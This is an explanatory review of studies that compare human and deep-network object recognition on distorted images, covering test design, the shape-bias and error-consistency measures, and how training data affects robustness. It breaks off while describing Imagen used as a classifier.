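# Human and machine robustness in object recognition, and the data each needs

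## How people and networks are tested on the same images

People can usually name the object in a photograph despite noise, blur or other distortion. Most automatic image recognition uses deep neural networks, which are layered computer models. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) concluded that these networks now recognize objects in distorted images as well as people do, but seem to rely on different strategies that need more data.

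That conclusion joins three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Researchers test whether networks are as robust as people by comparing their scores on the same degraded images. Strategies can't be observed directly, so researchers infer them from which images people and networks get wrong, and from which cues they follow when the cues in an image conflict. The claim about data requires a count or estimate of the images that a network or a person has seen. Much of the evidence on robustness and strategy comes from one laboratory test, which researchers at the University of Tübingen developed.

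### Networks and their training images

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe a deep neural network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. For object recognition, the network takes the pixel values of an image as input and outputs a probability for each category. During training, an algorithm feeds the network a labelled photograph, compares the output with the label, and changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct category. Over millions of such steps, the network learns to label photographs correctly without a programmer specifying what each category looks like.

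Labelled photographs usually come from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. In a 2012 contest, a network called AlexNet, trained on these images, labelled 50,000 photographs that were not in its training set. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, which was not a deep network. The best error rates have since fallen below 1%.

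Networks normally train on the same images several times, so their data can be counted in two ways. Dataset size is the number of different images. Sample size also counts repeats, so a network that goes through 1.3 million images 90 times has a sample size of 117 million. Data efficiency, or how much performance a learner gains from a given amount of data, can look quite different depending on which count a study uses.

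AlexNet's test photographs came from the same kind of source as its training photographs, so they are in-distribution images. A high score on such images can be misleading. If most boats in both sets float on water, a network can do well by labelling water as "boat". Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) argue in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that networks systematically exploit such shortcuts, and that tests should therefore use out-of-distribution images. These still show an object with a correct label, but their statistics differ from those of the training images, as with sketches, silhouettes or photographs covered in noise. An image is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set. Distortion robustness is how well accuracy holds up on degraded images, such as the noisy photographs.

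### A trial, step by step

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues designed the test that later studies reused with small changes. A person sees an image on a screen for 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a single glance. A patch of visual noise, called a mask, then replaces the image for another 200 milliseconds. The person then clicks on one of 16 categories: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. Someone guessing at random would be right 6.25% of the time.

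The timing varies between studies. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) showed each image for 300 milliseconds and gave people 1.5 seconds to answer. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are a common type of deep network.) Huber and colleagues, who tested children as well as adults, showed the image and the mask for 300 milliseconds each and set no deadline. The 2021 benchmark, which covers 17 sets of altered images, went back to 200 milliseconds. Its participants first completed 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures, with feedback after each one. They got no feedback during the experiment itself, so they could not learn from their mistakes on the distorted images.

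The 16 categories are broader than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include over a hundred breeds of dog, because most people looking at a German shepherd would say "dog". The network receives the same image and produces a probability for each of the 1,000 classes, which the researchers convert into one of the 16 answers. They use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to find which ImageNet classes belong to each category. In the 2021 benchmark, 227 of the 1,000 classes fall under the 16 categories, and the rest are ignored.

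The 2018 study on image degradation added up a network's class probabilities within each category and took the category with the largest total as the network's answer. Later studies average the probabilities instead. The difference matters most when an image is hard to recognize. Suppose heavy noise leads a network to give every class a probability of 0.001. Adding gives "dog" more than 0.1, because it includes more than 100 breeds, while a category with only two classes gets 0.002, so the network's answer will always be "dog". Averaging gives both categories 0.001. Geirhos and colleagues justify averaging by arguing that it treats the 16 categories as equally likely in advance, which fits a test that shows each category equally often. They decided against retraining the network's last layer on the 16 categories because any choice made in retraining could bias the result.

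Some newer networks need no conversion. A vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text, can compare a picture with the names of the 16 categories and pick the closest one.

### What the noise mask does

When a person looks at an image, signals first travel from the eye through a series of visual areas in the brain. Later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and cells within an area exchange signals with each other. Neuroscientists call this slower signaling recurrent processing. Most of the networks in these comparisons lack it and run only once from input to output. The mask is meant to make the comparison more even by interrupting recurrent processing in the brain before it can contribute much.

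There is good evidence that masks have this effect. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that a mask disrupts recurrent processing but leaves forward processing relatively intact. In the experiments it describes, masking significantly reduced people's recognition of objects only when the objects were partly covered. The mask in the object recognition test comes later than usual, though, at 200 or 300 milliseconds after the image appears. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* gives the typical delay as 25 to 150 milliseconds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports that recurrent processing starts right after the first forward signals reach the cortex, and that it helps people recognise even objects in plain view. The mask therefore probably cuts recurrent processing short without removing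 it, so human scores in this test measure neither forward processing alone nor what people can do with a proper look.

A time limit hurts people's recognition more for some images than for others. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people named 98.0% of upright objects correctly both after 150 milliseconds and with unlimited time. For objects in unusual poses, they got 98.9% right with unlimited time, taking about two seconds on average, but did much worse after 40 milliseconds. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used minimal images, which are fragments so small that most people fail to recognize them if they are cut any further. Recognition of these images kept improving with viewing time, and was better with unlimited time than after two seconds. The mask also impaired recognition more at 200 milliseconds than at longer durations.

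Neither of these studies used noise or blur, so they cannot show how much longer viewing would help with the distortions in the shared test. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might score higher with more time. They restrict their comparison to core object recognition, which means naming an object from a brief glimpse despite changes in its size, position, lighting or viewing angle. When a study reports that a network "matches human performance", the people in the comparison saw each image for a fifth of a second or slightly longer.

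### Accuracy, shape bias and error consistency

Accuracy is the share of images that a person or network names correctly. The 2021 benchmark averages accuracy over distortion levels and image sets. It leaves out undistorted images and any distortion level at which people average below 20%, so a network gets no credit for recognising images too distorted for most people.

Normalised accuracy is an observer's accuracy on distorted images divided by their accuracy on undistorted ones. If one observer falls from 90% to 72% and another from 60% to 48%, both have a normalised accuracy of 0.8. This is useful with young children, who may not recognise a clock even in an undistorted photograph and should not count as less robust for that reason. But it overstates the robustness of weak observers. Someone who guesses at random scores 6.25% with or without distortion, which gives a normalised accuracy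 of 1. Huber and colleagues saw no single correct choice and reported both normalised and unnormalised accuracy.

Two observers may be equally accurate but use different information. To test whether people and networks rely on shape or on surface texture, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the number of answers that name the shape, divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. For the elephant-skinned cat, "cat" counts as a shape answer, "elephant" counts as a texture answer, and "boat" is not counted. Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet.

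Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so it does not measure how often an observer recognises anything. An observer who named the shape in 19 images and the texture in one, and gave nonsense answers to the remaining 1,260, would still have a shape bias of 95%. Interpreting shape bias therefore also requires the share of images on which the observer gave one of the two valid answers.

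Error consistency asks whether two observers succeed and fail on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing people with networks. The calculation starts from the share of images on which the two observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. It does not matter which wrong answer each gives. Some agreement will occur by chance, and accurate observers agree often simply because they are both usually right: two observers who are each 95% correct must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same one. The measure, known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

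kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers are each correct on 80% of images. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they instead agree on 0.84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, 1 means that they always succeed and fail on the same images, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts.

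Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give kappa a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if the remaining outcomes were independent. In the example, it is as if one observer had copied half of the other's successes and failures.

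Kappa is harder to interpret when the two observers differ in accuracy. If a network is right on 95% of images and a person on 70%, they must disagree on at least a quarter of them, and kappa cannot rise above about 0.22 however similar their errors are. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, kappa is 0. A network can therefore look less human just because it is more accurate. Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the 2021 benchmark. When they recalculated the benchmark's results with confidence intervals, the overall gap between people and networks held up, but many of the differences between networks did not.

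Even a high kappa would not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different procedures but always return the same list. In their view, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### What can make the comparison unfair

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, set out a checklist for studies of this kind:

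- Isolate the property under study, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Give both sides conditions that are as equivalent as possible.
- Do not assume that a mechanism is necessary, or that people use it, because it is enough to solve the task.
- Test whether a finding holds for other tasks and other images.
- Watch for human bias, both in designing the experiment and in interpreting the results.

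One of their own experiments shows how much the choice of images can matter. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs or lowered their resolution in small steps until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, a drop known as the recognition gap. For computer vision algorithms on the same crops, the gap was only 0.14. Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the algorithms lacked.

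But people's responses had determined where the cropping stopped. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network instead of people, shrinking each picture until the network's probability for the correct answer fell below 0.5. The network's gap was 0.99 on these crops, which came from the same original photographs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the human gap is a share of people and the network's gap is a change in one network's probability. Still, the result removes most of the support for the earlier conclusion. Recognition collapses suddenly at some point for both people and networks, but on different fragments.

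The shared object recognition test has similar weaknesses. Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, which favours people. The cue-conflict images came only from pictures that all four of the networks under test had classified correctly, which favours the networks. Prior knowledge is also unequal. People have a lifetime of visual experience, while a network trained on ImageNet may already have processed the undistorted originals, because the benchmark's photographs come from ImageNet's training set (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*).

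People and networks also don't receive quite the same input. When an image is shown for 200 milliseconds, the eye and the early stages of vision filter out much of its fine detail, while a network gets every pixel. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images before giving them to a vision-language model, its average kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is the human average. Kappa can be higher when accuracies match, so some of the increase may come from that match rather than from the model seeing more as people do.

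## Networks trained on about a million images, 2017 to 2019

By 2017, a leading network had an error rate of 3.57% on ImageNet photographs, compared with about 5.1% for people. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked whether networks would keep this lead when the photographs were degraded.

### Blur and noise

Dodge and Karam used photographs of ten dog breeds and added either blur or random noise, at five strengths each. Fifteen people took part online, with unlimited time and example photographs of each breed to look at while they decided. Each picture first appeared at its strongest distortion. If a participant got it wrong, a milder version appeared later. If they got it right, the researchers counted all the milder versions as correct. This order kept people from recognising a distorted picture because they remembered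 a clearer version. Three networks went through the same procedure.

People correctly named 92.9% of a separate set of clean photographs. The networks did about as well as people on clean images but much worse on blurred and noisy ones. Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned the trained networks, which means they continued training them on new images, half of them distorted. Fine-tuning raised the networks' accuracy but left it well below that of people, perhaps partly because there were only 250 training photographs, 25 for each breed.

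Unlimited viewing time may also have helped people. A follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), showed eight people in a laboratory each picture for 100 milliseconds and used easier categories, such as elephants and flamingos. People again did far better than networks trained on clean images, but fine-tuned networks came close to them at most distortion levels and clearly fell behind only at the strongest. No noise mask followed the picture, which made the time limit less strict. The easy categories may have helped the networks too, as Dodge and Karam suggest that colour alone might be enough to tell some of these animals apart.

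### Twelve kinds of degradation

The Tübingen researchers ran their first comparison at about the same time, using the masked 200-millisecond test with 16 categories. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues tested three networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For the noise experiment, they turned each photograph grey, reduced its contrast to 30%, and shifted each pixel's brightness by a random amount. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a noise width of 0.1 means that each pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.1 in either direction.

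| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 49% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 42% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 28% |

VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were more accurate than people on images without noise, but far less accurate on images with a moderate amount of it. The gap was similar for eidolons, which are images scrambled to resemble what people see in the corner of the eye. At the level of scrambling where the difference was largest, people averaged 75.3% accuracy and the networks 38.3%. Low contrast affected the networks less. VGG-16 was about as accurate as people on low-contrast images, and it still got 17.5% right at 1% contrast, where people were guessing.

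In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 human trials. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but each of them judged more than a thousand images. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and the much deeper ResNet-152. How far they fell behind people depended on the degradation:

- With colour removed or replaced by opposite colours, networks and people did about equally well.
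- People were slightly better at low contrast, and when the researchers altered the strength or alignment of the wave patterns that make up an image (power equalisation and phase noise).
- People were much better with uniform noise, blur, rotation, three versions of the eidolon distortion, and high-pass filtering, which removes everything except fine detail.

As images got harder, people kept spreading their answers over all 16 categories, but each network increasingly gave a single answer. In the 2017 experiment, at a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. People were still right about 46% of the time at that noise level. The "dog" answers could come partly from the scoring method, which favours categories that contain many ImageNet classes, but "bottle" contains far fewer.

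A reviewer of Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 paper suggested that the networks might be badly calibrated. One could flatten a network's probabilities until answers drawn at random from them were as varied as people's, instead of always taking its top category. When Geirhos and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50 at a noise width of 0.1, its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 75% for people.

### Training on one kind of noise

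These comparisons put the networks at a disadvantage, because people have seen fog, rain and dim light all their lives, while the networks had trained mostly on clear photographs. Dodge and Karam made this objection to the 2017 Tübingen experiment. Geirhos and colleagues addressed it by training networks on distorted images from the beginning.

The training images were the ImageNet photographs in the 16 categories, about a fifth of the standard training set. Each network was a ResNet-50 trained on one type of image for 100 passes through the data. The program distorted the images as it loaded them, choosing the strength of the distortion at random from the levels used in the test.

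Each of these specialised networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The degraded images therefore still held enough information to identify the objects, and an ordinary network, ResNet-50, could learn to use it.

The same networks did badly on distortions they had not trained on. The most striking case involved two kinds of noise that both look to people like a layer of grain over the picture. Uniform noise shifts every pixel a little, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels completely black or white and leaves the rest untouched. A network trained on either kind scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on the other. Training on one distortion occasionally helped a little with another, but in other cases it made the network worse than one trained on ordinary colour photographs.

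Training on more types of image did not make networks robust to noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight types of image each, leaving out only uniform noise for one and only salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network reached high accuracy on all eight types it was trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the noise it had not seen. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

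This can happen because the two kinds of noise change pixels differently. At 30% contrast, every pixel in the original picture is between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise changes some pixels to exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white), so a network could do well by ignoring those and relying on the others, which are undamaged. This rule would not help with uniform noise of width 0.1, which changes almost every pixel slightly but keeps all values between 0.25 and 0.75, so none are pure black or white. Geirhos and colleagues did not work out what rule their networks had learned, but their results suggest that the networks learned to recognise objects through one particular kind of noise rather than a general way to separate objects from noise.

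The evidence for the human side of this contrast is weaker. The researchers measured people's accuracy on uniform noise but not on salt-and-pepper noise, and concluded from informal comparisons that people would do about equally well on both. Their broader argument about people rests on the other experiments, in which people recognised objects in images distorted by phase noise or eidolons better than the standard networks did, even though hardly anyone has seen such distortions in daily life.

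### Texture and shape

Both research groups suspected that a little noise harmed the networks' performance so much because the networks depended on texture. Noise changes the fine surface pattern of an image but leaves the outlines of objects mostly visible. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2017 that networks might treat noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of it.

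This went against a common view that networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to the shape features that matter in human vision. But in a normal photograph an elephant has both the shape and the skin of an elephant, so a network that identifies it correctly could have used either.

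The cue-conflict experiment separated shape from texture. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur, and for man-made objects it was a crowd of identical items, such as a picture filled with bottles. The researchers used a style-transfer program to redraw the objects with the surface patterns of the texture pictures. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. When they calculated shape bias, they left out the pairings in which both categories were the same.

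People had a shape bias of 95.9%, far higher than any of the four networks: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In a control experiment, another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and name the texture, so the human result doesn't simply reflect how people interpreted neutral instructions.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the training images caused the networks' texture bias. They made a dataset called Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing each ImageNet photograph once in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the object's shape, but its surface no longer indicates its category. To check this, they used networks that only process patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't combine them into larger shapes. Such a network included the right label in its top five predictions for 70% of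 normal ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the restyled ones.

A ResNet-50 trained on the restyled images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The two networks had the same design, and the researchers had added no new photographs of objects. ResNet-50's texture bias therefore came from training on photographs in which texture was enough to get the right answer, not from the network's design. Later researchers also raised shape bias by changing the order in which a network was trained on blurred and sharp images.

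The restyled training also made the network more robust than the standard ResNet-50 to almost all the distortions from the 2018 study, and nearly as robust as people, although the network had not trained on any of them. Training on noise had failed to produce this kind of transfer. The network did no better on blur, however. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail, which led the network to rely on sharp edges.

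The gains were smaller on a separate benchmark of 15 image corruptions. The average error score, where lower is better, was 76.7 for the standard network and 77.3 for the one trained on restyled images. The network trained on restyled images did better on noise but worse on several kinds of blur, on brightness changes and on image compression. Training on normal and restyled images together lowered the score to 69.3 and improved results on most of the corruptions.

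Geirhos and colleagues concluded that reliance on shape makes recognition robust, and that this might explain why people cope so well with distortion. The experiment doesn't establish this, because restyling changes shape bias but also exposes the network to a much wider range of colours and patterns, which could help with noise by itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that found restyling can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

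### Local and global shape

"Shape" can mean the curve of a handle or the arrangement of a whole object. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that this distinction mattered for networks. They tested VGG-19 on pictures that people name easily and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. It recognised 2 of 20 glass figurines and 2 of 40 outline drawings, but 20 of 40 black silhouettes. The network must have used some information about shape, since the silhouettes contained nothing else.

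To find out what kind, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. In one version they cut up the object and rearranged its parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. VGG-19 still recognised five of the six, while people who saw each picture for one second named only 23% correctly. In the other version they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these correctly, while VGG-19 recognised none and its guesses included poodles and other curly-haired dogs.

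Six images are very few, and the network had five guesses for each picture while people had one. But the results for people and the network were so clearly opposite that these problems are unlikely to explain them. Baker and colleagues concluded that the network used local pieces of contour and had no access to the shape as a whole.

Burgert and colleagues later reached a similar view by a different route and used it to challenge the cue-conflict experiment. They point out that the experiment's textures also contained local shapes, such as the bottles in a bottle texture, and that style transfer strengthened the signal for the texture category by spreading the texture over the background as well as the object. Earlier results support the point about the background. When Baker and colleagues confined a texture to an object's silhouette, VGG-19 gave the texture category a higher probability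 than the shape category in only 23 of 40 images. Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with filled silhouettes.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting cues against each other. When they smoothed the images to reduce texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. By their own measure, about half of the texture remained, so the 80% probably understates how much the network needed texture. When they cut the images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape, the network kept 83%. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. Shuffling small pieces leaves texture almost intact, so the network's accuracy should have stayed high if texture were enough for it. "Local cues" is therefore a better description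 than "texture" of what these networks used.

### The view in 2019

By 2019, the common reading of these experiments was that people are robust to distortion in general and networks are not. Networks could match or beat people on any distortion included in their training. But images can be distorted in unlimited ways, and Geirhos and colleagues argued that training on all of them was not feasible. They did not settle whether the cause was the design of the networks, the training method or the training images. The restyling experiment suggested that the images were the cause, but it changed only their appearance and did not test the effect of training on many more photographs.

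Specialists disagreed about how important the failures were. One reviewer of Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 paper found them unsurprising, because networks can be expected to do poorly on data unlike their training data. Another saw the human results as a target and expected much better algorithms "in short order". By 2021, Geirhos and colleagues had reported partial success in closing the gap between networks and humans.

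## Seventeen datasets and 52 networks: what more training data did

By 2021 some networks had trained on hundreds of millions of images. To test whether these networks had caught up with people, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered images. Two networks were more accurate than people on average, and both had trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

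### The images, the people and the networks

The 2018 experiments had shown different images to different people, which was enough to measure accuracy but not to find out whether people and networks fail on the same images. For the new benchmark, several people judged the same images. In all, 90 people gave 85,120 answers in the laboratory.

Twelve of the 17 datasets repeat the kinds of degradation from 2018, such as noise, blur and rotation. The human score for each of these comes from only four people, who each gave 1,120 or 1,280 answers. The other five datasets are sketches, silhouettes, images reduced to their edges, cue-conflict images, and photographs redrawn in the style of a painting. Between five and ten people judged each of these. Geirhos and colleagues tested a few people in a darkened room rather than a large online sample so that they could control the timing, the screen and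 the viewing distance.

Of the 52 networks, 40 had trained only on ImageNet:

- 24 standard convolutional networks
- eight networks trained without labels
- five networks from a study of adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network
- three vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and compares every patch with every other.

The remaining 12 networks had larger training sets. Eight had 14 million images, Noisy Student had 300 million, CLIP had 400 million, and two SWSL networks had 940 million. These figures count each image once, even if a network saw it repeatedly during training. Nearly all the networks came ready-made from other research groups. This gave the researchers a wide range to test, but networks with different training sets often also differed in size, design and training method.

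### Training without labels

People learn to recognise new objects without hundreds of labelled examples, so one might expect networks that learn without labels to behave more like people. The eight such networks in the benchmark used contrastive training. A program makes altered copies of each photograph, and the network learns to give similar internal descriptions to copies of the same photograph and different descriptions to copies of different photographs. A final layer, trained with labels, turns these descriptions into categories.

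Most of these networks were no more robust than the standard ones. The exception was SimCLR, whose three versions did better on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images. During training, SimCLR crops photographs, changes their colours and blurs them. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained with labels on images altered in the same way were just as robust. The gain therefore came from altering the images, a technique known as data augmentation, and not from learning without labels.

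### Training on adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered in this way. The five networks in this group all had the ResNet-50 design and differed in the maximum strength of the perturbations used in training, which ranged upward from zero.

Shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the perturbations, but robustness to ordinary distortion did not. Average accuracy was 54.5% for the network trained without perturbations, 55.1% with the weakest and 50.1% with the strongest. Geirhos and colleagues were most struck by the 50% drop in accuracy from rotating an image by 90 degrees.

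These results are evidence against the 2018 explanation that reliance on shape makes recognition robust. The networks trained with the strongest perturbations relied more on shape but were less robust to distortion. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) reported a similar result in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with added noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, but its average accuracy on the 17 datasets rose only from 56% to 57%.

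### Transformers and larger training sets

Accuracy varied most with the size of the training set. The table gives average accuracy over the 17 datasets and average error consistency (kappa) with people.

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| People | | about 72% | 0.43 |
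| CLIP (transformer) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 1.3 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| SimCLR, four times normal width | 1.3 million | 67.7% | 0.179 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

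Geirhos and colleagues show the human average only in a graph. Exactly two networks scored above it, so it must lie between the third-highest network score, 70.8%, and the second-highest, 73.3%. The human figures in the table come from the later work by Wolff and colleagues.

In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how much each factor affected accuracy. They coded training-set size as either standard ImageNet or larger. Larger training sets had a highly significant effect (p < 0.001). Using a transformer had no significant effect overall (p = 0.86), but the effect of training-set size depended on the network's design (p = 0.02 for the interaction). The regression explained 58% of the variation in accuracy. Its errors did not quite follow the normal distribution that the method assumes, so the p-values may be somewhat inexact.

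In the published scores, convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet averaged 54% and transformers 65%. With larger training sets, both averaged about 70%. These averages suggest that the transformer design helped mainly when training images were relatively few, whereas Geirhos and colleagues describe the benefits of transformers and of data as additive. This reading is tentative because each group had only three transformers.

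The regression treats 14 million and 940 million images alike, so it cannot show whether accuracy keeps rising with more data. The individual scores suggest that most of the gain came by 14 million images. With roughly the same ResNet-50 design, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 65.4% when the training set grew about elevenfold to 14 million images, and to only 67.7% with the 940 million used for the SWSL model. This comparison is rough because the training methods also differed. A wide SimCLR network matched the SWSL model's accuracy with about one seven-hundredth of the images, thanks to its augmentation and probably its greater width.

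Noisy Student's large lead may also be partly due to augmentation. According to *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Noisy Student was trained on images distorted in several ways, including by rotation. One of the 17 test datasets also consists of rotated images.

A much larger network, ViT-22B, later took first place. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a network with 22 billion adjustable weights, trained on 4 billion images. Its best version scored 83.7%, less than a point above Noisy Student, which had about a thirteenth as many images. The image resolution used for a last round of training on ImageNet made a larger difference. The three versions of ViT-22B differ in that resolution, and Jaini and colleagues list their scores as 83.7%, 79.8% and 63.9%.

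### Why CLIP did well

CLIP, a vision-language model made by OpenAI, came close to people on every measure in the 2021 study. Geirhos and colleagues tested several possible reasons. The amount of data could not be the whole explanation, since Noisy Student had a training set of similar size but its errors were much less like people's. Better labels were another possible reason, because about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, but a ResNet-50 trained on the new labels was no more robust than a standard one.

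CLIP's training method, which matches images with text, was not enough by itself either. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer did poorly on nearly every dataset, so the method seems to have worked well only with the transformer.

CLIP's score also depends on the words researchers give it. The benchmark result of 70.8% averages over 80 phrases containing each category name. With a single phrase per category, "A bad photo of a ...", Jaini and colleagues measured 55.0%, slightly below a standard ResNet-50. CLIP could therefore appear nearly as robust as people or no better than an ordinary ImageNet network, depending on which phrases the experimenters chose after training.

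### Agreement on errors

More accurate networks did not always make more human-like errors. Noisy Student was the most accurate network in the 2021 study, but its kappa with people was lower than the standard ResNet-50's. CLIP had the highest kappa, at 0.281, but Klein and colleagues showed that many such differences between networks are too small to be reliable. Larger training sets (p < 0.001) and transformers (p = 0.02) both had significant effects in the regression for error consistency. The effect of more data also depended on the training objective.

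The average combines two patterns. On 12 datasets, including noise, rotation, contrast and the eidolon distortions, the best networks were more accurate than people, but networks with higher accuracy did not agree more with people about which images were hard. This may be partly because a difference in accuracy between networks and people limits the values kappa can take.

The other five datasets were sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and blurred images. People were more accurate than the networks on these, and networks that came closer to human accuracy also made more human-like errors. Training on more data made networks more accurate and their errors more human-like. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL were the first networks that Geirhos and colleagues had found to agree more with people than with standard networks.

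Networks trained on ImageNet agreed closely, even when their designs differed. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. If so, changing the training images should affect a network's errors more than changing its design. They tested this on the five datasets without distortion levels (sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and restyled photographs). Kappa between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Kappa between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the restyled photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, was lower on every dataset and fell to 0.09 on the restyled test images. But on silhouettes it was 0.67, compared with 0.71 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, so changing the training images does not always change the errors much.

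### What the average leaves out

An average over 17 datasets gives colour changes, which hardly affect people or networks, the same weight as blur. Two observers with the same average may also have different weaknesses. Wichmann and Geirhos, who co-authored the benchmark, pointed out in 2023 that none of the 52 networks came close to people on blurred images, not even the two with higher averages than people.

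Jaini and colleagues found a different weakness in Imagen, a network that Google built to generate pictures from text and trained on 860 million images. To make it classify a picture, they added noise to the picture and had Imagen reconstruct the original once for each category, guided by a phrase such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the category with the most accurate reconstruction as Imagen's answer.

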